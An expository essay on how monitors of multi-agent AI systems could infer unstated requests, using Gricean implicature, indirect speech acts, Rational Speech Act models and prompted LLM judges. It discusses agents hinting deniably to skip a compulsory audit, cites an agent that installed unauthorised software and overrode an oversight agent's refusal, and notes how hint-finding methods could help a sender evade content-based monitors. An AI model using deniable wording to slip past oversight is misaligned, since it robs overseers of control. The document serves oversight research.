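# Inferring unstated goals from agent messages with formal models of pragmatic reasoning

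## Implied requests and what a monitor has to decide

AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out tasks with little human direction, now often work in groups and write to one another in ordinary language. A monitor is a person, program or model that reads an agent's messages and decides whether to flag them. If an agent writes out a forbidden instruction, the monitor can find it in the text. But agents, like people, can also imply a request, and then the monitor has to work out what the sender meant. Pragmatics, the study of how speakers convey more than their words literally mean, offers theories, some of them mathematical, of how listeners do this. It is still unclear whether those theories can help a monitor.

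Suppose one agent prepares a company's software releases and another audits each release before it goes out. Shortly before a deadline, the release agent writes to the audit agent, "The audit always holds us up, doesn't it?" The same words could be a routine grumble or a request to skip the audit.

The example is invented, but the conditions for it exist. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, describes a framework called MegaAgent in which agents compose their own messages about plans, findings and coordination, with no fixed workflow. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that DeepMind set 100 agents to work on 71 mathematics problems and gave them a public bulletin board and private direct messages. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that they would lose all credit if they tried to bypass verification, so an agent seeking help to bypass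 it had a rule to evade and a private channel for asking. Messages can also spread beyond the agents first involved. In tests at Microsoft, a single malicious message passed along a chain of agents, collected private data from each one and drew in agents that had no part in the original exchange.

### How a remark can carry a request

The philosopher H. P. Grice, in *Logic and Conversation* (1975), introduced the term implicature for what a speaker conveys beyond the literal meaning of the words. The hearer recovers it by asking why the speaker put things that way. Grice started from the observation that conversation is usually a joint effort with some accepted purpose, however loose. Under what he called the Cooperative Principle, each party makes the contribution which that purpose requires at that stage. Four groups of maxims spell this out:

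- Quantity: give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more. (Grice had doubts about the second half.)
- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid obscurity and ambiguity.

Speakers often break these maxims. Some do it quietly and mislead the hearer. Some openly opt out ("my lips are sealed"), and some face a clash between maxims, as when a full answer would need evidence they do not have. Flouting matters most for implicature. The speaker breaks a maxim so blatantly that the hearer cannot take it for an attempt to deceive. In Grice's best-known example, a teacher writes a reference for a pupil who wants a philosophy job, and mentions only that the pupil's English is excellent and his attendance regular. The teacher knows the pupil, so ignorance cannot explain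 the omission, and a teacher who refused to cooperate would not have written at all. The reader can make sense of the letter only by supposing that the teacher wants to convey, without writing it down, that the pupil is no good at philosophy.

The audit agent can reason about the release agent's message in the same way. It runs the audits and knows how long they take, so the remark gives it no new information, which violates Quantity. "Always" is probably an exaggeration, a minor violation of Quality. Nothing suggests that the release agent has stopped cooperating. The remark makes sense if the release agent wants something done about the delay and expects the audit agent to recognize this. Grice framed the maxims around the exchange of information but said that the scheme needed widening to cover "influencing or directing the actions of others", which is what a request does.

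"Something done about the delay" is vague, though, and hard to make more precise. The release agent might want the audit skipped, shortened, or started earlier next time, or it might only want a little sympathy. Grice accepted that several suppositions will often make sense of a remark equally well, and held that the implicature is then an open-ended "this or that or that". Unger and Buschmeier (2025), in *Conversational Implicatures*, treat this range of possible meanings as a matter of degree. When Peter offers Mary coffee and she replies that she does not want energizing drinks at this time of day, she strongly implicates that she does not want coffee, and weakly implicates that she does not want cola or tea either. On that scale, the audit remark fairly strongly implicates "I would like this to go faster" and more weakly implicates "skip it", which is the implicature a monitor would be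 looking for.

A monitor can also infer too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* describes the objection that Grice's reasoning, applied consistently, produces implicatures that nobody intends. "Some athletes smoke" normally implicates that not all do, supposedly because the speaker would have said "all" if that were true. "Several athletes smoke" is also a stronger statement, yet hardly anyone who says "some" means to deny "several". The derivation looks convincing mainly when the hearer already knows what the speaker meant. A monitor that used this method to search every complaint for a hidden request would find many that the agent never intended.

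A speaker can also cancel an implicature. The encyclopedia's example is a woman who answers an invitation to a party with "I have to work", which implicates that she is not coming, until she adds that she might be able to leave early. The release agent could cancel explicitly by writing "The audit always holds us up, doesn't it? Run it in full anyway." Context can also cancel the implied request. If the agent makes the remark a day after the release, while the two are reviewing the schedule, there is no audit left to skip, so the remark no longer reads as a request. Cancellation is possible because the truth of the literal statement never guarantees the truth of the implicature. For the same reason, if anyone challenges the release agent later, it can say that it was complaining about delays, which the audits do cause. The agent has deniability, meaning that an innocent reading is available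 and keeps others from holding it to the intended one.

Grice gives the example of an adult who is deliberately obscure in front of a child, hoping that another adult will understand and the child will not. If the other adult notices that the obscurity is deliberate, they can also infer that they should keep the message from the child. A monitor reading messages between two agents is in a position much like the child's. It may be a better reader than a child, but it lacks whatever background the agents share, and every step of Grice's method depends on shared background.

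### Conventional requests and hints

Grice explains how a hearer recovers any kind of unstated meaning. Implied requests have their own literature, under the heading of indirect speech acts. A speech act is something a person does in speaking, such as asking, promising or ordering. In *Indirect speech acts*, Searle (1979) described the indirect kind as a case where the speaker means what the sentence says and also something more. For example, a speaker who says "I want you to do it" states a wish and, by stating it, requests the action.

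"Can you pass the salt?", the standard example of an indirect request, is literally a question about ability. *Indirectness* (Ruytenbeek, 2024) explains that such sentences work because they refer to one of the conditions for a proper request: that the hearer is able to act ("Can you shut the door?"), that the hearer will act ("You will shut the door"), or that the speaker wants the action ("I would like you to shut the door"). They also name the action. *The evolutionary social psychology of off-record indirect speech acts* (Pinker, 2007) treats the salt request as effectively "on the record" because the form is so conventional that, at an ordinary dinner, the speaker can't plausibly deny having asked for the salt. If the release agent wrote "Can you skip the audit?", a monitor could recognise the request without a theory of implicature.

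A hint such as "The chowder is pretty bland" may also get the salt passed, but the speaker has named no action, and the hearer can let the remark go by without refusing anything. Pinker, following the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, calls such improvised requests off record, and the audit message is one of them. Ruytenbeek's *Indirect Speech Acts* takes a rough grammatical test for the difference from the linguist Jerrold Sadock. "Can you please close the window?" can only be a request, because "please" does not fit inside a genuine question about ability. The audit remark has no natural place for a "please". Hints still follow patterns, though. Searle noted that "It's cold in here" can serve as a request to shut a window or turn on the heating, and Ruytenbeek argues that naming an unwelcome state of affairs is itself a conventional way of asking. "The audit always holds us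 up" fits that pattern well, but it does not specify which action the speaker wants.

People most often make requests indirectly to be polite, since a bare command assumes the hearer is willing, and they soften it by habit. A large cross-cultural study of requests, described by Rose (1992) in *Method and scope in cross-cultural speech act research*, found that speakers of every language studied favoured conventionally indirect requests and used hints least often. The study used questionnaires and concentrated on Western languages, so the ranking may not hold everywhere. The finding is still enough to rule out a monitor that treats indirect requests as a warning sign, because it would flag ordinary politeness.

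*Rationales for Indirect Speech* (Lee and Pinker, 2010) tested when people expect a speaker to hint. In one scenario, a new employee who wants help with a statistical analysis says, "I'm probably going to miss the deadline because of this problem." The study asked 114 people to rate how likely the speaker was to use this hint and four blunter or politer wordings. It varied how much time the favour would take, how well the two colleagues knew each other and whether the hearer was the speaker's boss. These changes affected how polite a wording people expected but did not push them towards hints, whereas scenarios involving a bribe, a threat or a sexual advance did. A hint may therefore carry some information about what the speaker is asking for, though these were judgements about fictional people, and overworked employees also hint when they want help.

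### Four things to infer

A monitor that flags the audit message as a violation has reached four conclusions: what the words literally mean, what the sender meant by them, what goal lay behind that meaning, and whether the goal was illegitimate. These conclusions need different evidence, but they are easy to conflate. A monitor can be right about one and have no basis for the next.

The literal content of the release agent's message is easy to understand. The agent has stated that audits regularly cause delays and invited agreement. Someone who understands that perfectly may still not know what the agent meant. Grice also gives an example of this. A asks how a friend is getting on in a new job at a bank, and B replies that the friend likes his colleagues "and he hasn't been to prison yet". The words are clear, but B might mean that the friend is the sort to give in to temptation, or that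 the colleagues are treacherous, and A may well have to ask.

A monitor can know what an agent is requesting without knowing its goal. If the release agent writes "Please skip the audit on this one," the request is clear, but the reason may be that a customer is waiting, that the same code passed an audit an hour ago, or that the release contains something an audit would find. The monitor can't tell which from the agent's cooperation in the conversation. Grice saw that people can share an immediate aim while their further goals conflict, as when two people mend a car together and each plans to drive off and leave the other stranded.

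Suppose next that the goal is also known, and the agent only wants to save an hour. The request is routine if company policy lets small patches go out without an audit, but if the audit is compulsory, the same request with the same motive is an attempt to get around a safeguard. No theory of meaning can distinguish these cases, so the monitor needs information about the policy and who has authority to waive it.

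Harm can also follow a message that contains no request, stated or implied. *Ambient Persuasion In A Deployed AI Agent* (2026) documents an agent that installed 107 unauthorised software components and overrode an earlier refusal by an oversight agent. Beforehand, the lead researcher had forwarded a technology article, written for human developers, for discussion. A monitor that inferred intentions perfectly would have been right to let that message through.

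### How to score a monitor

In content-based oversight, a monitor decides from the text of messages alone, without evidence about actions, effects or the sender's internal states. It can read the audit remark, for example, but not check whether the audit then ran.

Two numbers describe how well a monitor does. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent messages, or innocent senders, that it flags. The AUC is the chance that it scores a random guilty case above a random innocent one, where 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is guessing. If a monitor gives two guilty messages suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three innocent ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it ranks five of the six guilty-innocent pairs correctly, for an AUC of about 0.83. To catch both guilty messages, it must flag everything scored 0.4 or higher, which includes one of the three innocent messages, a false-positive rate of 33%. To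 flag no innocent messages, it must set the threshold above 0.6, and then it misses one of the two guilty ones. The AUC is the same at both thresholds, so a good AUC alone does not show that a usable threshold exists.

Published scores also depend on what the monitor had access to. *Beyond the Transcript* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.993 for detecting collusion among auction bidding agents of the same kind, and 0.854 when the agents were of different kinds. That monitor examined the agents' internal states and estimated how far their private exchanges changed their bids, so its scores are weak evidence of how well a monitor could do by reading the text alone.

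There are three views on whether and how a monitor can handle a message like the audit remark. The first is to build an explicit model of the speaker and use it to infer which goals would make this wording a sensible choice. The main candidate is the Rational Speech Act (RSA) model, a Bayesian descendant of Grice's account in which a listener interprets an utterance by reasoning about why a speaker would choose it. The second is to ask a language model in plain words whether a message is harmful, manipulative or suspicious, and to rely on what it learned about implied meaning in training. The third is that deniable speech defeats any monitor that reads only content, because a careful sender can pick words that many innocent senders also use. This view draws on Pinker's work on why speakers choose deniable wording.

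## Inferring the goal by inverting a model of the speaker

People routinely infer the reasons behind each other's choices. For example, a colleague who takes an umbrella to lunch probably expects rain. A Bayesian model of the speaker formalizes this reasoning by assigning a probability to each available message under each possible goal, then using Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each goal is given the message sent. A monitor that uses this method needs a decent model of the sender but no list of suspicious phrases.

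### From literal meaning to implicature

*Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) introduced the RSA model, and *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (Goodman and Frank, 2016) generalized it. The basic version has three layers.

At the bottom is the literal listener, who hears an utterance u and updates only on its literal meaning. This listener rules out every state of the world w in which u is false and weights the rest by their prior probability P(w):

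L₀(w | u) ∝ ⟦u⟧(w) × P(w)

The term ⟦u⟧(w) is 1 if u is true in w and 0 if u is false in w. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side for each w by its sum over all w gives probabilities that add up to 1.

In the middle is the speaker, who knows w and wants the literal listener to believe it. The speaker gives each utterance a utility:

U(u; w) = log L₀(w | u) − cost(u)

The first term is 0 when the utterance would make the literal listener certain of the truth. It falls as the utterance leaves more doubt, and it is minus infinity for a false utterance. The cost covers things like length. The speaker then chooses by a softmax rule, which favours utterances with higher utility without always picking the best one:

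S(u | w) ∝ exp(α × U(u; w))

When α is 0 the speaker chooses at random, and when it is large the speaker nearly always takes the best option.

The top layer is the pragmatic listener, who inverts the speaker:

L₁(w | u) ∝ S(u | w) × P(w)

Suppose the release agent reports, "Some of the tests passed." Beforehand, there are two equally likely possible states, one in which all the tests passed and one in which only some did. The agent could have said "some" or "all", neither utterance has a cost, and α is 1. "Some" is literally true in both states, so a literal listener who hears it still assigns each state a probability of 0.5. "All" is true only in the first state, so hearing it would make the literal listener certain that all the tests passed.

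If all the tests passed, the speaker's utilities are log 0.5 for "some" and log 1 for "all". The exponential turns these back into 0.5 and 1, so the speaker says "some" with probability 1/3 and "all" with probability 2/3. If only some passed, "all" is false and the speaker always says "some". A pragmatic listener who hears "some" compares these probabilities of hearing it, 1 and 1/3, and assigns a probability of 0.75 to only some of the tests having passed. With α at 4, a speaker who knows that all the tests passed says "some" only about 6% of the time, and the listener's probability rises to 0.94.

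In the model, "some" implicates "not all" because the speaker could have said "all" and did not. The model contains no separate rule for this inference. Goodman and Frank describe an experiment about letters that might have cheques inside, which varied whether the speaker had opened all of them. A speaker who has opened only a few cannot know that all of them contain cheques, so "some" reveals less about the rest. People's judgements changed with what the speaker knew, in the pattern the model predicted.

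Frank and Goodman originally tested their model with a simpler game. They recruited 745 people online, split them into three groups, and had each person place bets after seeing three objects, such as a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. Speakers bet on which word they would use for a given object. Listeners saw a word such as "blue" and bet on which object the speaker had in mind. The third group learned only that the speaker had used some unknown word, and their bets measured how much each object stood out, which served as the prior. The model's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the speakers' bets and 0.99 with the listeners'. The listener correlation fell to 0.87 when Frank and Goodman dropped the cases where the model predicted 0 or 100.

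Those figures make the model look better than it is. Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, reanalysed the original trials. In about a third of them the word fitted only one object, and in about 40% reasoning could not settle which object the speaker meant. Considering the speaker's other options would identify a single object in only about 17%. Across three new experiments, a literal listener with the salience prior predicted people's choices as well as RSA did. They also examined a replication that used only the solvable cases, in which 64% of listeners chose the object RSA favours when they heard a colour word. Only 35% did when they heard a shape word, and most of the others chose the most eye-catching object.

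This is a problem for RSA as a theory of how people listen in a quick online game. It is less of a problem for a monitor, which can do the calculation even if people don't. But the monitor does depend on speakers choosing their words as the model assumes, because otherwise inverting the model won't reliably recover their goals. The evidence here is more favorable, since Sikos and colleagues also found that people in the speaker's role were informative. Goodman and Frank present RSA as describing listeners who assume that speakers are rational, and they leave open how rational speakers really are. That open question matters much more for monitoring than for the psychology of listening.

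### Treating the goal as unknown

In the basic model the listener already knows what the speaker wants, which is to inform. A monitor does not know this. Goodman and Frank describe an extension, uncertain RSA, in which the listener infers the type of speaker, s, along with the state of the world:

L₁(w, s | u) ∝ S(u | w, s) × P(s) × P(w)

The variable s can stand for the speaker's goal, the topic, the speaker's knowledge or how the speaker uses words. The listener scores every combination of state and speaker type. To get the probability of a particular goal, the listener adds up the scores of all combinations that contain it.

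Their main illustration is exaggeration. A friend who says that an electric kettle cost a thousand dollars might want to report the price or to express annoyance at it. Kettles almost never cost that much, so the literal explanation has a very low prior probability, and the listener concludes that the friend paid too much and is annoyed about it. According to Goodman and Frank, models of this type account for nearly all of the explainable variance in how people interpret hyperbole, irony and simple metaphors. A listener would interpret the exaggerated "always" in the audit remark the same way, because the release agent's feelings about audits explain it better than the audits' record does.

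Politeness is a closer precedent, because the listener has to infer a motive. In *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020) modelled a conversation in which Bob asks Ann for her opinion of his poem. Ann wants both to inform Bob and to make him feel good, and φ, between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives to informing him. Her utility for an utterance is φ times its informativeness, plus 1 − φ times how good it would lead Bob to think his poem is, minus a penalty for longer utterances. Bob does not know φ, so he infers it together with the quality of the poem.

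Some utterances reveal more about Ann's motive than others. If she says the poem was terrible, it probably was, and she is probably not trying to be kind. If she says it was amazing, Bob can't tell whether the poem was good or Ann was being kind. Ann can anticipate these inferences, so the full model adds a third aim, which is to influence what Bob concludes about her motives. A speaker who wants to seem both honest and kind about a bad poem tends to say something like "It wasn't terrible."

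Yoon and colleagues tested the full model on 202 people. Each read twelve scenarios that stated Ann's true opinion, from zero to three hearts, and whether she wanted to be informative, kind or both. They chose what she would say from eight options: "terrible", "bad", "good", "amazing" and the negation of each. The full model explained 97% of the variance in their choices, a version without the kindness aim explained 96%, and a version with only the aim of informing explained 83%. The 97% figure alone therefore does not show that all three aims are needed, but a stricter comparison, which penalises flexible models, favoured the full version by a factor of at least 50,000.

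This experiment asked what people would say given a goal, whereas a monitor must infer the goal from what was said. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2016) tested this inference directly in *Talking with tact*. Forty-five people read what Bob said about Ann's cake and how he really felt about it, then rated how likely it was that he wanted to be honest, nice or mean. An earlier version of the politeness model explained 82% of the variance in those ratings.

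That is good evidence that people infer goals roughly as the model predicts, but it has two limitations for monitoring. First, the participants knew how Bob really felt. If he gives the cake two hearts out of five and calls it amazing, his motive is easy to guess. It is much harder to guess from the word "amazing" alone, and a monitor that sees only the text of messages will often have no more than that. Second, the model did worst with unfriendly speakers. In a companion experiment, 35 people learned Bob's goal and inferred his opinion. When a mean Bob called the cake amazing, they took it as sarcasm and concluded that the cake was bad. The model could not reproduce this because it had no way to represent sarcasm.

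The same approach can be applied to text that language models write. In *Inside you are many wolves*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave language models the politeness scenarios and fitted the 2020 model to their answers. Among commercial systems, the versions that reason at length before answering put more weight on informing and less on pleasing. Among open models, the weights shifted most in the first quarter of preference training, and the choice of starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback data or the training method. The inversion therefore gives interpretable results for AI senders, but these weights summarise a model's behaviour over many answers to scenarios in which the prompt included the true opinion. A monitor that has to judge a single remark can't average over many answers.

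### A likelihood ratio for the audit remark

The same machinery can be applied to the release agent. Call its possible goal A: getting the audit skipped. Suppose it can send one of three messages:

- direct: "Please skip the audit on this one."
- hint: "The audit always holds us up, doesn't it?"
- neutral: "The release is ready for you."

In basic RSA, utility depends on the chance that the listener ends up believing the truth. A sender with goal A wants an action, so the chance that the audit agent complies takes its place. This is a simple case of a motivated speaker, one who wants the listener to reach a particular belief or action whether or not it is warranted. The sender also pays an exposure cost, which reflects how badly things would go if someone else read the message and held the sender to it:

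U(u; A) = log P(comply | u) − exposure(u)

When α is 1, the exponential cancels the logarithm, so each message's score is its chance of compliance multiplied by e to the power of minus its exposure cost. Dividing each score by the total, 0.401, gives the probability that a sender with goal A picks that message.

| Message | Chance of compliance | Exposure cost | Score | Probability under goal A |
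|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.95 | 3 | 0.047 | 0.12 |
| Hint | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.303 | 0.76 |
| Neutral | 0.05 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.12 |

With these inputs, which are all invented, the sender hints about three times out of four. The direct request would almost certainly work, but the penalty for exposure cancels its advantage. The neutral message is safe but achieves little.

Suppose an innocent sender, one who does not want the audit skipped, makes the remark 5% of the time, because people and agents do complain about audits. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a message is under one hypothesis about the sender's goal than under another. Here it is 0.76 divided by 0.05, or about 15.

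A ratio of 15 is not enough to conclude that the release agent probably wants the audit skipped, because that also depends on how common such agents are to begin with. The ratio also doesn't indicate whether wanting the audit skipped would be against the rules.

The result is very sensitive to the innocent rate. If innocent senders make the remark 20% of the time, because audits at this company are slow and everybody says so, the ratio drops to about 4. If they make it 1% of the time, the ratio rises to about 76. Changing how carefully the sender chooses has a smaller effect: the ratio is about 7 with α at 0 and about 19 with α at 2. A sender with goal A can't make the remark more than 100% of the time, so with an innocent rate of 5%, no model of the speaker can produce a ratio above 20. The innocent rate is therefore the most influential number in the calculation, and the RSA part does not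 supply it. A company could estimate it by counting complaints in messages that it already knows to be harmless.

When a monitor's number comes from a calculation, anyone who doubts it can say which input they think is wrong. They could not do this if the monitor simply returned "suspicious". Suppose someone points out that company policy allows the release agent to ask openly for a waiver. The exposure cost of the direct request then falls from 3 to 0. A sender with goal A now asks outright 73% of the time and hints only 23% of the time, and the ratio for the hint falls from 15 to about 5. The remark and the innocent rate are unchanged. The ratio falls because the agent could safely have asked for the audit to be skipped, so its failure to ask suggests that it did not want that. A filter that searches for incriminating phrases cannot take this into account.

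The calculation can also count in the agent's favour. If innocent senders use the neutral message 94% of the time, they are about seven and a half times more likely to send it than a sender with goal A is.

Ratios from several messages can be multiplied, so weak evidence can add up to strong evidence, but only if the messages are independent given the goal. Three complaints with a ratio of 15 each would give 3,375, which is far too high if the release agent complains habitually. A habitual complainer who has complained twice will very likely complain again, so the third complaint provides almost no evidence about goal A. The model can account for this only if someone thinks to include a habitual complainer among its speaker types.

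### Where the alternatives and numbers come from

The example allows only three messages, but a real agent can write anything. Suppose the list included a second hint, "We're cutting it fine today", with the same chance of compliance and the same exposure cost as the original. A sender with goal A would split its hints between the two, and the probability of the audit remark would fall from 0.76 to 0.43. If innocent senders still make that remark 5% of the time, the ratio falls from 15 to below 9, although nothing about the release agent has changed. Grouping all hints into one category would fix the arithmetic, but someone would then have to decide which messages are hints, which the monitor was supposed to do.

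Grice's account already had a version of this problem, since it seemed to predict that "some" implicates "not several". RSA makes the same prediction if "several" is among the alternatives, but not otherwise. Goodman and Frank list how people arrive at their alternatives as an open question, and add that the computation can become prohibitive as the number of utterances or world states grows. Yoon and colleagues got their close fit with eight permitted utterances, and acknowledge that real speakers have a potentially infinite set, including evasions such as "It's hard to write a good poem."

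The utilities are no easier to estimate. Yoon and colleagues could estimate how much Ann valued honesty and kindness because they had told participants what Ann wanted. To estimate how much an agent values avoiding exposure in a comparable way, a monitor's designers would need messages from agents whose goals they already knew.

Even with every input in place, the basic model makes some errors that matter to a monitor, such as missing what odd wording implies. If two messages have the same literal meaning but one is longer, the model's penalty for length makes the longer one less likely by the same factor in every state of the world. That factor cancels out, so the pragmatic listener draws the same conclusion from both messages, whereas people draw different ones. In an example from Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation*,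 "Alex caused the audience to laugh" suggests that Alex did it by accident, while "Alex made the audience laugh" does not. Bergen, Levy and Goodman (2015), in *Pragmatic Reasoning through Semantic Inference*, present implicatures of this kind as a challenge to the early Bayesian and game-theoretic models. Modellers have since found ways to derive them, though Bergen and colleagues think that certain implicatures inside larger sentences expose a deeper limit in the models' architecture. A monitor should not use a version with this flaw, because strange phrasing is one of the few visible traces that a coded message might leave.

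The basic RSA model can also fail to match people's behavior when prior expectations are strong. "Mary came", as an answer to who came, normally suggests that only Mary did. Cremers (2022), in *Exhaustivity and anti-exhaustivity in the RSA framework*, showed that under certain conditions the basic model instead predicts that the speaker means Mary and Peter both came. If everyone expects Peter to come with Mary, a speaker can save effort by leaving him out, whereas a speaker who saw Mary alone would make the effort to say so. Cremers tested for this effect in people and did not find it, though speakers' choice of message did depend on prior expectations, as RSA predicts. The best-fitting models had the "only Mary" reading built in as a separate mechanism. In the audit case, a basic RSA monitor that expected tests and audits to go together might interpret "The tests passed" as a report that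 the audit had passed too, and so miss the omission it should notice.

### Letting a language model supply the inputs

Tsvilodub and colleagues describe three ways to supply the alternatives in a pragmatic model: write them by hand, collect them in experiments, or have a language model generate them. Only the last could handle agents whose messages are unrestricted. In *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents*, Liu, Arumugam and colleagues (2026) argue that cognitive models make good blueprints for such systems because they specify which steps a language model should carry out and in what order. Their survey includes two systems that use RSA ideas to compose messages. One drafts several candidates, simulates how different audiences would react and recommends the best. The other improved how well a wide range of language models played Wavelength,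 a guessing game that depends on giving good clues. A sender could use the same methods to find a hint that works.

*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the most developed example for reading messages, a program designed to infer beliefs and goals from descriptions of what people do and say. A language model proposes which hidden variables matter (a goal, a belief, what the person has seen) and suggests a few possible values for each. It then estimates probabilities, such as how likely someone with a given belief and goal is to take a given action. The program combines these estimates using Bayes' rule. If the answer is too uncertain, the program adds another variable or looks further back in the story, and tries again.

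One test question is about a florist who sees a batch of fresh roses. A monkey then nibbles the petals without her knowledge, and she starts arranging the roses in a customer's anniversary bouquet. The question is whether she believes the roses are fresh. AutoToM's initial model included the state of the roses, what the florist saw and what she believed, and it gave a 50% probability that she believed they were fresh. The program then added her action and her goal to the model, so it could use the fact that she had started making the bouquet.

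On five benchmarks of such questions, AutoToM averaged 80.9% with GPT-4o as its language model, against 63.4% for GPT-4o alone. The gap was widest on a benchmark with exceptionally long contexts, at 75.5% against 44.0%. When researchers specified the variables by hand, the average was 82.7%, so automating that step lowered it by only 1.8 points. GPT-4o is now an old model, and AutoToM might improve a newer model's scores by less.

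AutoToM has two weaknesses that would matter in monitoring. Zhang and colleagues report that the language model can misjudge probabilities when several hypotheses resemble one another. "Wants the audit skipped" and "wants the audit done faster" are very similar hypotheses, and an error that turned an innocent rate of 20% into 5% would inflate the ratio in the audit example from 4 to 15. The program also chooses between models by how certain an answer they give, minus a small penalty for complexity. That suits test questions that have a right answer, but an ambiguous remark may leave the goal unclear, and a procedure that keeps adjusting its model until the answer is certain could wrongly settle on one goal.

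Tsvilodub and colleagues studied the parts of such a system separately, in three case studies. None of the three runs RSA, but they deal with the same problem of supplying alternatives. In the most ambitious one, a language model judges which of Grice's maxims a remark violates and proposes what the speaker might have meant. The system then picks the best match from four options. In one item, someone asks how Alex's performance at a talent show went and gets the reply "Alex sang a song," which is meant to imply that it was dull. The test used 120 such items, which 285 people also answered, and 20 items from earlier research.

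Averaged over three language models, the step-by-step system chose the intended reading more often than the same models did when asked a single plain question. The gain came from the two weaker models, GPT-3.5-turbo and a small Llama model. GPT-4o did about as well without the extra steps. The system still did better than the plain question when the researchers removed the maxims and kept only the step that proposes interpretations, though including the maxims improved the results slightly more.

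People rated the language models' proposed interpretations about as natural as ones the researchers had written. The step that checked for violated maxims was less reliable. In GPT-3.5-turbo, where the researchers examined this step, it flagged nearly every maxim for nearly every remark, while people were more reluctant to do so. Tsvilodub and colleagues could tolerate this because a later step picks out the most plausible violation, but a monitor that treated each violation as a warning sign would raise many false alarms.

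The two projects seem to disagree about whether GPT-4o benefits from explicit structure, possibly because their tasks differed. Zhang and colleagues attribute AutoToM's advantage to long stories and nested beliefs, where there is a lot to track. Tsvilodub and colleagues used vignettes of a few sentences. If this difference in tasks explains the disagreement, explicit inference would help a monitor more when reading weeks of messages between two agents than when judging a single remark.

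A language model's answer about what goal the sender probably had may differ from the output of Bayes' rule. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", which could be true but which nobody can sensibly assert. They asked language models what a speaker could say in each of several situations, and separately asked which situations a speaker could be in, given what she had said. The two sets of answers would match if the models were inverting a model of the speaker, but they did not match. When a speaker's evidence pointed to rain but she believed it was dry, the models answered that she would say only that it was not raining. Yet as listeners they accepted that the odd sentence could have come from her. Such mismatches were more frequent when the models reasoned before answering, and their written reasoning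 suggests that they were recalling a rule about the paradox instead of thinking about the speaker.

The study covers only one unusual type of sentence, but it supports AutoToM's approach, in which the language model estimates the separate probabilities and the program does the inversion. The estimates are still guesses unless someone checks them against real messages. For the audit remark, the innocent rate is the most useful estimate to check, because it affects the ratio most and ordinary message logs contain many harmless complaints to count.

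## How reliably language models recover implied meaning

Instead of modeling the speaker, a monitor could use a prompted judge, which is a language model asked what a message implies or whether it is suspicious. Language models learn from text full of people hinting, complaining and dodging questions, along with replies from people who understood them. A model that predicts such text well has probably learned a lot of pragmatics. The designer doesn't have to list alternative messages by hand or estimate how bad exposure would be for the speaker. The model may also have learned things the designer would not think to include, such as how software teams talk just before a deadline.

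A designer could build a prompted judge for the audit remark by writing a prompt that describes the two agents' jobs, includes the audit policy and the last twenty messages, and asks, "Is the release agent trying to get the audit skipped? Answer with a number from 0 to 100." The model can answer immediately or write out its reasoning first. Because its answers may vary from run to run, the designer might average several to get a suspicion score, then send any message that scores above some threshold to a person. To monitor for something else, such as requests to share passwords, the designer only has to rewrite the question.

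This score is harder to check than a likelihood ratio. If the judge gives a score of 70, nobody can see what it assumed about how often innocent agents make the same complaint. The designer can ask for that estimate too, but the judge may not have used it to produce the score.

Some of the best evidence for simply asking the model comes from Wavelength, a game in which one player gives a clue to a number on a scale and the other guesses the number. On a scale from hot (0) to cold (100), for example, the clue might be "early winter". *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) collected 40 human guesses for each of 100 such problems and gave the same problems to language models, the newest from early 2025. The largest models guessed about as accurately as people did, and the guesses of the best model in each family typically correlated above 0.9 with people's average guesses. RSA helps models choose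 clues in this game, but it did not significantly improve their guesses. Tsvilodub and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4o did about as well without the extra steps.

People's guesses varied more than the models' did, though. Several numbers are reasonable for "early winter", and the models tended to concentrate on too few of them. A judge with the same tendency might report only one reading of the audit remark when there are two.

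### Yes-or-no implicatures

Early tests were much less encouraging. *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) tested models on 600 short exchanges in which an indirect reply means yes or no. For example, "I wore gloves" means no in reply to "Did you leave fingerprints?" For most models, the researchers checked whether the model gave a higher probability to the exchange followed by "which means no" or by "which means yes". These probabilities weren't available for GPT-4 and ChatGPT, so those models had to write the answer. People averaged 86.2%, and guessing would score 50%.

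Models that had only learned to predict text did little better than guessing. The largest version of GPT-3 scored 57.7% without examples in the prompt. BlenderBot, a much smaller model with extra training on dialogue, scored 53.4%, which is evidence against the idea that exposure to conversation is enough. The models that did well had learned to follow instructions from training data in which each example had its own instruction. GPT-4 scored highest, at 81.8%, and reached 86.5% when the prompt included five worked examples of the reasoning. Ruis and colleagues could not be certain that the instruction training made the difference, because the companies had not disclosed how they trained their models. Their cleanest comparison was between two Cohere models of the same size that differed only in this training. With five examples in the prompt, the instruction-trained model scored 75%, compared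 with 65% for the other.

GPT-4 had therefore matched the average person on this test by 2023, but it was weaker on implicatures that depend on context, as when someone turns down a nightcap by saying "I've gotta get up early." Other implicatures need almost no context. "Some", in reply to "You know all these people?", nearly always means no. Both people and models often found the context-dependent kind harder, and for GPT-4 the gap between the two kinds remained large however many examples the prompt contained. The audit remark depends on context in the same way as the nightcap reply.

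Much smaller models can learn the yes-or-no task if their training includes explanations. In *Understand the Implication*, Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues (2025) trained models with one to two billion parameters on indirect answers. Some versions learned from the correct label alone, and others also saw short reasoning that led to it. They measured F1, which combines how many cases a model finds with how often it is right, and where 100 is perfect. Their best model, Gemma-2-2B from 2024, scored 70 before this training, 82 after training on labels, and 93 after training on labels and reasoning. The last score matched that of a Llama model 35 times its size that had not received this training.

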